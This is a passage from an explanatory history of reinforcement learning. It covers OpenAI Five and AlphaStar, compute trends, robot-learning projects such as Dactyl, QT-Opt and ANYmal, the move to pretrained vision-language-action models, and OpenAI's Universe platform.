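Dota 2 and StarCraft II have long matches played in real time. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game of Dota takes about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's agent made about 20,000 decisions. At each decision it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from on average, depending on the character. StarCraft offers far more choices, because a single order combines a type of action, any subset of the player's units and a target. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) puts the number at about 10²⁶ per step.

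OpenAI (2018) hoped that "systems which solve complex video games will be highly general", with uses outside games. OpenAI chose Dota in particular for more practical reasons. In a Y Combinator podcast interview, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), co-founder Greg Brockman described going down a list of the most-watched games. League of Legends came first, but unlike Dota, it did not run on Linux and had no interface through which a program could play.

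The new games were messier than Go, but they still ended with a winner and a loser, and thousands of copies could run on computers at once. The biggest technical loss was tree search. Dota's code takes milliseconds to compute each frame, while a Go program takes nanoseconds to update the board, and a player who cannot see the opponent's army cannot compute the position that will follow a move. Without a search to correct each move, both laboratories went back to the basic rule of reinforcement learning and its credit assignment problem, now with thousands of decisions in every game.

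### The one-on-one bot

OpenAI began with the one-on-one Dota 2 bot that Sutskever later cited in his case for self-play. In August 2017 it beat the professional player Dendi on stage at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) states that the bot used neither imitation learning nor tree search. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot went from barely matching a highly ranked player to beating top professionals in only a month. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that it could play only as the character Shadow Fiend, and only against another Shadow Fiend.

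The project needed little new science. Szymon Sidor, one of the researchers, said on Y Combinator's podcast that a colleague had spent three months writing a bot by hand, and that a learning bot beat it after a week or two of engineering. But one test player consistently beat the learning bot until the team varied its training games more.

Brockman also tried imitation learning on one small skill, walking in front of one's own soldiers to slow them down. The network copied the zigzag movement but made it even when no soldiers were there. A colleague then trained it further by reinforcement learning, and it became better at the skill than any player they had seen. OpenAI's stage bot did not use imitation, but DeepMind later trained its StarCraft agent in the same order, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

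### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five, the system for the full five-player game, began training from random parameters in June 2018. Five copies of one neural network controlled the team's five characters, called heroes. Most of the network's 159 million parameters were in a recurrent layer, which carries a memory from each step to the next. The agent needed a memory because enemies remain on the map after they walk out of sight. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing details such as positions, health and items, instead of an image of the screen.

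The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that puts a limit on the basic learning rule. Let A be the amount by which an action turned out better than the value function had forecast. Let r be the action's probability under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO changes the parameters to increase

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

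where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10 per cent, the update gains nothing by raising it above 12 per cent. If a bad action had a probability of 10 per cent, the update gains nothing by lowering it below 8. One lucky or unlucky stretch of play therefore cannot change the policy very much.

The agent did not have to wait for the end of a match to learn. It trained on stretches of about half a minute and used the value forecast at the end of each stretch to stand in for everything that came later. Rewards also counted for less the further off they were. With a discount factor γ per step and T = 0.133 seconds between decisions, the agent's planning horizon was

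H = T / (1 − γ)

so that γ = 0.9993 gives about three minutes. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from one minute to 14 over the course of training.

The team also gave the agent a shaped reward, which it wrote at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game. A win earned 5 points, an enemy barracks 6 and a unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death cost 1. Late in a match such events come more often and count for more, so the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks at the 30-minute mark was therefore worth about 1.3 points. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward, which stopped the two sides from finding ways to profit together. A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how much the heroes shared:

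hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Training began with a low τ, so that each hero could learn from its own successes, and ended with τ at 1.

Berner and colleagues tested how much reward shaping mattered in a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. On their rating scale, random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8 points means the stronger side wins 80 per cent of games. The agent reached 155, well above their hand-written bot at about 105, but it needed much more experience than with shaped rewards. The version that beat the world champions scored 254. Rewarding only the final result was enough for competent play in Dota, but nobody has shown that it could produce an agent able to beat the champions.

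The current network played itself in 80 per cent of training games and an earlier version in the other 20 per cent. An agent that faces only its latest self can forget how to beat strategies it has stopped using. The program gave each old version a score and lowered it whenever the current agent won, so old versions that could still beat the current agent came up more often.

Self-play alone did not solve exploration. In Dota 2, a powerful monster called Roshan waits in one place on the map, and a team that kills it gets valuable rewards. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so they never discovered that a stronger team could win. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in each training game, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that even weak agents occasionally killed it.

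### Restrictions and results

OpenAI Five played only part of Dota 2. It could use 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules decided which items and abilities to acquire and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The agent saw all its information at once, while a human player has to click around the map to find it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the human time of about 250 milliseconds.

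In August 2018 OpenAI's Dota 2 system lost both its games at The International. From October onwards it won all 12 of its recorded games against professional teams, the last two on 13 April 2019 against OG, the reigning world champions. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI attributed the wins mainly to eight times more training compute, which came from continuing the same training run.

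OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether people could discover a reliable way to win. The system won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4 per cent). These include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without them, the rate is 99.0 per cent. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams won more than once, but four days is a short time to look for weaknesses.

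### Carrying the network across updates

Dota's publisher changes the rules regularly, and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and inputs. Restarting training after each change would have taken months, so the team modified the trained network in a way that preserved its behavior and then resumed training. It used this procedure, which it called surgery, more than 20 times in ten months.

Suppose a layer computes Wx from its inputs x, and the team wants to add some new inputs, such as the time until a resource appears. It extends W with columns of zeros:

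new W = [W 0]

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the network's output is initially unchanged. Training then moves those weights away from zero if the inputs are useful. New actions needed more care, because an agent given control of something it has never used will misuse it and then adapt its whole strategy to the mistakes. OpenAI introduced such changes in a small share of the training games and gradually raised that share. Surgery let OpenAI move the agent to a new version of Dota eight days before it played OG.

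After the match, OpenAI trained a second network, Rerun, from random parameters on the final version of the game. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI Five, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. Surgery had saved time while the project was changing, but it had left the older network weaker than one trained from scratch.

Surgery is a narrow form of transfer, since the network moved only between versions of the same game. Even adding heroes was difficult. Early in training, learning with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17. But when OpenAI tried to expand its strong agent's pool to 25 heroes, its play with the new ones reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks and was not going to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI did not establish the reason. More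 encouragingly, the agent could play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself as teammates.

### AlphaStar's human start and its league

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind first trained their StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, to predict the actions in 971,000 recorded matches by human players in the top 22 per cent. They then refined it on 16,000 wins by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, it ranked above 84 per cent of active players.

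They did this because exploration is hard. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since it does not know how to use them. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to build them and use them well over thousands of steps, which random variation will almost never produce. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) states that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

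Human games also influenced the reinforcement learning that followed. AlphaStar received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no points for resources or kills. But training also penalized it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained to copy human players. In some games, it was also rewarded for following a strategy from a human match, such as the order of the first 20 units and buildings. The penalty and the reward kept human strategies in use while the agent improved.

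Hidden information made it harder to estimate value, so during training Vinyals and colleagues gave the value function information about both players' units. The policy still received only its own player's view, and AlphaStar did not need the value function when it played people. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82 per cent of games when it trained with the extra information and 22 per cent when it trained without it.

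Strategies in StarCraft can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent in plain self-play may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time without becoming stronger overall. DeepMind therefore trained a league of 12 agents at the same time and regularly saved frozen copies of them to use as opponents.

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone.
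- Three "main exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The main agents spent about a third of their games in self-play and most of the rest against past players that were still hard for them to beat. The program chose each past player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's chance of winning and p is a constant. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01. The league trained for 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips for each of the 12 agents, and produced almost 900 players. Among the players of Protoss, one of the game's three races, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter but only about 200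 among the main agents alone, so the main agents had mostly become stronger instead of cycling through strategies.

### AlphaStar's results

A preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, in December 2018. Miles Brundage had put the chance of an AI beating a professional by the end of that year at 50%. However, the conditions favoured the program. It did not have to move a camera around the map, it could act more often than the final version, and it played one race on one map. TLO was not playing his usual race. MaNa later won a game against a prototype that did have to move the camera.

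For the final test, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view. It played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, which placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. It was not the best player in the world, so it did not quite meet the milestone that researchers in the 2016 survey had expected in about 2022. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous single games do not show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could study it and play it repeatedly. MaNa said that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

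### Whether self-play alone was enough

Vinyals and colleagues measured what the human games contributed by removing them and then restoring their uses one at a time. To save computation, they used one map, one race and a shorter training run, without exploiters. The table gives each agent's Elo rating, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
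| The game's built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the easiest opponent that comes with the game. When it only started from human play, reinforcement learning raised its rating just 84 points above imitation alone. The big improvement came when the penalty also kept the agent close to human play throughout training. In these tests the human games mattered far more than the exploiters, which raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824 when both kinds were added to the league.

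Self-play from scratch might still work in StarCraft, since the experiment's training run was short and a much longer one might have got past its early difficulties. All of AlphaStar's extra rewards came from human data, so the agent without that data had only wins and losses to learn from. OpenAI Five started from random play but had a far richer reward, and OpenAI added random changes to its training games to help it explore. People helped both systems past the stage where agents learn almost nothing from random play, by supplying recorded games for StarCraft, and a scoring system and hand-written shopping rules for Dota.

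Two years after announcing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind found human data critical in StarCraft II, a harder game, in a project that David Silver helped lead. This is evidence against the idea that AlphaGo Zero had made human data unnecessary in general.

### Compute as a trend

In May 2018, while preparing OpenAI Five, OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis that many people read as an explanation for results like these. OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000 times in total. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given only a sevenfold increase. The analysis covered systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero.

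The unit was the petaflop/s-day, or a million billion calculations a second for a day. AlexNet had used about 0.006, so the 300,000-fold increase implies roughly 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI thought no one should be confident that the growth would stop soon, because companies could still buy many more chips. The forum post *On AI and Compute* describes its author's first reaction, that powerful AI might be closer than people thought. Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

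Carey's caution was closer to what happened over the next two years. If the compute used in the largest training runs had kept growing tenfold a year, the record would have reached about 50,000 petaflop/s-days by April 2019. OpenAI Five had used about 770 when it beat OG. That figure excludes the machines that played the games, but tripling it to include them still gives less than a twentieth of the projected record. AlphaStar's training was on a similar scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used about 3,640, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. The largest training runs kept growing after that, but more slowly than in OpenAI's original trend, and they trained language models instead of game players.

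### One game per agent

Both projects changed researchers' opinion of the methods they already had. OpenAI chose Dota because it seemed out of reach, and expected to need something like hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system sets intermediate goals and another pursues them. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) calls it surprising that neither the Dota agent nor the StarCraft agent used it. PPO was enough once OpenAI ran it at a large enough scale. According to a remark from the period, preserved as a link title in the *‘OA5’ directory*, to solve a hard problem in reinforcement learning "you just scale", provided that "you have a lot of experience".

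OpenAI Five needed a constant supply of new games, because training on the same experience two or three times instead of once made it learn about half as fast. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be impractical outside a game or a simulator. Berner and colleagues expected their method to work in any two-team contest that a computer could simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, which includes many games but few other tasks.

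The agents' skills also did not transfer to other games. OpenAI Five's inputs were quantities such as Roshan's health, and its outputs were Dota commands, so connecting the network to StarCraft would have required rebuilding its inputs and outputs. AlphaStar used a separate network for each StarCraft race. When the publisher changed the official set of maps a few weeks before the final test, DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old set.

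OpenAI wrote in 2018 that it would ultimately judge its Dota system by its application to real-world tasks. It reused Rapid, the system's training software, to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but the network controlling the hand was new and had never played Dota.

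## Robots that learn by trial and error, 2017 to 2022

After AlphaGo Zero, people hoped that reinforcement learning would be applied to physical machines. OpenAI's robot hand was one of several attempts to do this between 2017 and 2022. Some researchers trained a policy in a physics simulator and then moved it to a real robot. Others had groups of real robots practise one task hundreds of thousands of times.

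### Why robots are harder than games

A Go program can play many games at once, much faster than people do, and start each new game by clearing the board in memory, but a robot has to practise in real time. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable two-legged walk typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real machine. The robot's parts would wear out in that time, and it would often fall and need a person to pick it up.

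Rewards are also harder to obtain for robots. The software that runs a game of Dota records who won, but engineers have to use cameras or other sensors to determine whether a robot succeeded, and the sensors can be wrong.

Training in a simulator avoids wear on the robot and long waits for data, but a simulator never matches the real machine exactly. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the differences for OpenAI's robot hand. Tendons pull the joints of the real hand, while the simulator applied force to the joints directly. The simulator also treated all contacts as rigid, although real surfaces deform slightly. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings changed with air pressure and temperature. OpenAI could not simulate this well, so it did not let the policy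 use those sensors.

### A hand trained in randomized simulators

OpenAI's system Dactyl controlled the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 independent movements. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. Dactyl had to turn a block in the hand's palm to a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

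Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a network with a memory by PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The reward at each step was

reward = d(before) − d(after)

where d is the angle between the block's orientation and the target. The hand earned 5 more for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Dactyl therefore received useful feedback on almost every movement and did not have to find a whole solution by chance.

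To deal with the reality gap, OpenAI trained in many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomization. At the start of each attempt, the program multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. It varied the damping of the joints even more, and added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. Although none of these versions was accurate, a policy that can cope with all of them is more likely to cope with the real hand, which may behave like one more variation.

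The network's memory helped it adjust to each version. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the memory's contents, with 80 per cent accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the network with memory reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 3.5 for a network without memory.

Randomization made learning much slower. Dactyl needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task in one fixed simulator and about 100 years to do equally well in the randomized one. OpenAI could generate two years of experience an hour, so the 100 years took about 50 hours of computing.

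The extra practice was necessary, because the policy trained without any randomization reached a median of zero targets on the real hand. Removing only the random physics, or only the delays and other effects that the simulator left out, reduced the median to two. Even with all the randomization, the policy did far worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50. Its ten real trials ranged from one target to 50.

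Dactyl did not learn a general skill for handling objects. OpenAI had to train the block policy further before it could turn an eight-sided prism, and the retrained policy reached a median of five targets. The researchers never got more than a few turns in a row with a ball. The hand also kept breaking during the experiments, and repairs changed how it behaved.

### The Rubik's Cube

OpenAI then trained the same kind of hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, which was much harder to handle, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves needed to solve the puzzle. The network learned only to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

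OpenAI had chosen Dactyl's random ranges by hand. For the cube it used automatic domain randomization, which starts with a single simulator and widens each range as the policy improves. Suppose a physical quantity, such as friction, varies between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. From time to time the program sets friction exactly at H, leaves the other quantities random and measures how many moves the policy completes. Then

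- if the average is above a high threshold, H increases by a fixed step;
- if it is below a low threshold, H decreases by the same step.

The same test adjusts L, with the directions reversed. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. In an experiment on the block task, policies that started with narrow ranges also learned much faster than policies that faced wide ranges from the beginning.

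The cube policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than a quarter of OpenAI Five's total. To test it, OpenAI gave the hand a solved cube and had it perform a standard scramble, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube. The full sequence had 43 steps (26 face turns and 17 flips), and the half sequence had 22. The table shows the results of ten trials for each policy.

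| Training | How the system tracked the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Half sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
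| Same policy as the row above | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full sequence in two trials out of ten, and only with a cube that had sensors to measure the angles of its faces. The sequence was especially long, since almost any scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. If every step had the same chance of success, a 20 per cent success rate over 43 steps would mean that each step succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, so even a skilled hand will usually fail at a task this long if it cannot recover from a drop.

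The policy could also still make several turns and flips when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together or poked it with a stuffed giraffe, though its training had included none of these. In simulation, flips took about four seconds each once the policy had handled a cube for a while, 1.6 seconds less than its first flip. When the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. Akkaya and colleagues concluded that the policy was learning about the particular cube and hand while using them.

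The 2018 block policy proved fragile. When OpenAI ran it on the 2019 equipment, the median number of targets it reached fell from 13 to two, presumably because both the hand and the simulator had changed. A policy trained for much longer, with automatic randomization, reached a median of 42. OpenAI could reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but it needed thousands of simulated years of practice for one object in one laboratory.

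### Practice on real robots

Google avoided the reality gap by training on real robot arms. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained seven industrial arms to pick objects out of a bin. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and a camera above its shoulder. Alex Irpan had published an essay on the failures of deep RL four months earlier.

The arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, using about 1,000 training objects. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots unattended at night and on weekends. Grasping suits this kind of practice because an arm can reset the task itself by dropping the object, whereas a task like slicing bread would require someone to supply new loaves.

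An arm received a reward of 1 if it ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height, and lost 0.05 for each step it took. To check for success, the system had the arm drop the object and then used the camera to look for a change in the scene. Random movements would almost never have earned the reward of 1, so Google started with a hand-written program that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time. Google switched to the learned policy once the policy succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts.

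PPO needs fresh experience from the current policy, which would have been impractical with real arms. QT-Opt used Q-learning instead, which can learn from old attempts by any policy. A network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. For each recorded step, training moves this estimate towards

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next camera image, the maximum is over all possible next actions a′, and γ is the discount factor. If the best next action has a value of 0.8, the step costs 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.67. To find a good action, the program tried 64 random movements, kept the six that the network rated highest, and drew 64 more from around those six.

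Trained on the recorded attempts alone, QT-Opt's policy picked up unfamiliar objects 87 per cent of the time. After training on another 28,000 attempts, made using the policy as it improved, it reached 96 per cent. An earlier Google system that chose each movement only for its immediate chance of a successful grasp scored 78 per cent, although it had learned from 900,000 attempts. QT-Opt also learned useful tricks without instruction, such as knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip.

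The 96 per cent success rate comes from a test in which the arms put each object back, so easy objects stayed in the bin. When one arm had to empty a bin of 28 objects, its success rate over 30 attempts was 76 per cent, partly because the last few objects were small and stuck in corners. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) reports a 70 per cent success rate for the same algorithm on a different robot with different objects, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

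QT-Opt is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work on real robots when they can measure success and reset the task themselves. But the practice taught the arms only one short skill, with a limit of 20 steps per attempt. A robot that had to learn every household skill this way would need enormous amounts of practice, unless much of what it learned from one task carried over to the next.

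### Learning to walk

In robotics, reinforcement learning succeeded most clearly with legged robots. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal, about the size of a medium dog. Its stiff limbs and good bearings behave almost like ideal rigid bodies, but its motors are much harder to simulate because they contain springs and respond with delays. The researchers recorded how the real motors responded to commands, trained a small neural network to predict the response, and put that network into the simulator.

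This simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary computer with one graphics processor, and no training session took longer than 11 hours. The learned policy then ran on the real robot without further training and beat its previous speed record by 25 per cent. A separate policy got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took the robot outdoors. They trained it only on simulated hills, steps and other rigid ground, but it crossed mud, snow, rubble and running water. It used no cameras, only sensors for its joints and its body's motion. In an underground robotics contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the policy controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without failing. The robot could also climb steps with a load of ten kilograms, although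 the simulator had never included such a load.

A policy trained directly by trial and error, using only the real robot's limited sensors, did not learn to cross rough ground in a reasonable time. The researchers instead first trained a "teacher" policy that received exact information about the terrain and the robot's contact with it, which only a simulator can provide. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using the real robot's sensors. The program also adjusted the terrain to keep it moderately difficult as the robot improved, much as self-play provides an opponent of the right strength.

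Lee and colleagues concluded that "simulating the astonishing variety of the physical world may not be necessary". That conclusion has held up well for walking. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) credits training in simulation with the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, but says robot hands have not benefited as much.

One reason is that rewards are harder to design for handling objects than for walking. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) points out that many kinds of walking need only small changes to a single reward for moving as commanded. Stacking plates and opening a jar need different rewards, and both are hard to design.

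Manipulation is also harder to simulate than walking because the simulator has to represent the objects a hand picks up, as well as the robot. A walking simulator has to represent only the ground and one robot, which its engineers can measure. OpenAI's model of a Rubik's Cube alone had 26 pieces and 66 possible movements. *Sumo* (2026) argues that real objects vary too much for designers to randomize every possibility, and that this is why successful manipulation in the real world has so far come from human demonstrations. Hands also depend more on touch, which is difficult to simulate. Mistakes are harder to correct too, since a walking robot that slips can often take another step to recover, but a robot hand usually can't retrieve a cube it has dropped.

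These obstacles may not be permanent. In the 2025 work on humanoids, two robot hands learned from scratch to pass an object between them, using a reward split into goals for where the fingers should touch and where the object should go. *Closing the Reality Gap* argues that simulation is underrated for hands and proposes better models of touch and of motors. Both approaches rely on careful engineering for the task or the machine, so they are less general than the algorithm they use.

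### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research a year after the Rubik's Cube result. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the work, said in a 2021 Weights & Biases podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, that he had disbanded the team. An OpenAI spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had made the decision in October 2020. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reported the closure on 20 July.

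Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. He said that when OpenAI started the team, it thought "we can go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He later came to believe that pretraining, meaning training on a large body of existing data before any particular task, gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points". Language models could learn from huge amounts of text, but robotics had no comparable source of data. The figure of 100 was an informal estimate, and he did not say how he arrived at it.

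He was still confident in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. But its goal was general intelligence, and other research looked like a faster way to get there. The spokesperson also said that other methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, were producing faster progress.

Money may also have mattered. VentureBeat noted that robotics is expensive and that OpenAI was starting to sell access to its language models. Zaremba did not give money as a reason, but it fits his account, because OpenAI had limited staff and computing power and a more promising use for them.

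Zaremba had led one of the most ambitious attempts to train robots by trial and error, but his views had changed considerably. In the interview, he also advised anyone starting a robotics company to choose a simple task with a large market, hire many people to operate robots, record a million examples and train a model to copy them. He said researchers were excited about reinforcement learning but almost shied away from supervised learning, which kept surprising him with how much it could do. He thought that models with a good understanding of video would make manipulation easier to learn, although in 2021 they needed too much computing power.

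### Robots built on pretrained models

Google's robotics research moved in a similar direction. In 2022 its SayCan system used a language model to plan and a value function to check whether each step was possible. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to a table. For each skill, SayCan computed

score = usefulness according to the language model × chance of success according to the value function

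and the robot carried out the skill with the highest score. Suppose someone asks for help with a spilled drink. With invented numbers, the language model might rate "pick up the sponge" at 0.6 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the value function might put their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. The scores are then 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The language model supplied common sense about cleaning that the robot would have needed a very long time to learn by trial and error, while reinforcement learning still supplied the estimate of what the robot could do.

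RT-1, which Google presented in December 2022, used one network for many tasks. The network took in camera images and a written instruction and produced the robot's movements. It learned by imitating demonstrations that people had recorded by operating robots, much as Zaremba had recommended the year before.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee considers the next model, RT-2 of July 2023, the turning point for the field (*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026). Google took a model that had already learned from text and images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. The earlier training already covers what a sponge looks like and what people do with one, so the robot data mainly has to teach the model how to move.

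Several companies now build robots in this way. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, introduced its first such model, π0, in October 2024. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company reported that a later version, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms although its training demonstrations of folding came only from much smaller robots. It had trained on the industrial arms for other tasks. Dactyl never showed this kind of transfer and needed more training even for a prism. The laundry milestone in the 2016 survey was harder because it also set a standard for speed and quality.

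New uses still need new data, but starting from a pretrained model reduces the amount. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence let outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload their own recordings, and the company's computers train the model further on them.

Reinforcement learning still has a role, usually after a system has learned from people. Researcher Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* argues that robots will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulators afterwards. The company Skild AI used a similar order to teach robots soccer. Its S1 system first practised drills based on human movement. It then went through more than 140 years of simulated self-play before playing on real robots, according to Humanoids Daily's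 *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Skild's robots come closer to what Sutskever had hoped for from his simulated wrestlers, but they started from human movement, and soccer is still a game with a score.

OpenAI returned to robotics as well. By September 2026 it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May, according to *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Some of the jobs were to run a large, permanent operation collecting data from real robots, which Zaremba had said the first team lacked. General models were still weak at precise physical tasks. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 did well at tasks that needed only rough movements, but succeeded just 10 per cent of the time at a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force.

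In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was building a humanoid robot and that its "brain" was harder to make than its body (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*). He also hinted at a demonstration in 2027 (bdnews24, 2026, *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race*). A month later OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team for the second time. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company moved the researchers to other teams because it had changed its mind about how best to build general-purpose robots, and that its general models had begun to control robots themselves.

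## Unfamiliar levels, open worlds and the web, 2016 to 2022

Agents can practise more easily in software than on physical robots, and software offers far more variety than Go or Dota. Almost a year before AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI set out to train general agents on that variety by treating every program on a computer as a game.

### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which an agent used a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Universe ran each program on a remote desktop, so it did not need access to the program's code. The first release had about a thousand environments, including Atari games, browser games and tasks on web pages.

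OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it thought "would be a major step towards general intelligence". It pointed out that nobody could explain the rules of a different board game to AlphaGo and expect it to play. Agents usually started from scratch and "twitch[ed] randomly" through tens of millions of trials, and OpenAI hoped that a wide range of tasks would give them knowledge they could reuse. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could be applied to robotics, language "and whatever else". In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016), who worked on the project, suggested that the new strategic battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets". Within a few years, the static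 text of the internet turned out to matter much more than he expected.

Rewards were already difficult to obtain. An Atari emulator keeps the score at a known place in memory, but other games store it in many different ways, so OpenAI trained a network to read the score from the screen. Of the 1,000 browser games in the release, only 100 came with a reward function. The agents also had to handle delays, because the programs kept running while the network computed its next action.

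The early results were mixed. After an hour of training, an agent scored +17 at a sped-up version of Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version scored −11. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. But the agent could not solve some of the browser tasks by trial and error, and OpenAI solved them by having it copy recordings of people.

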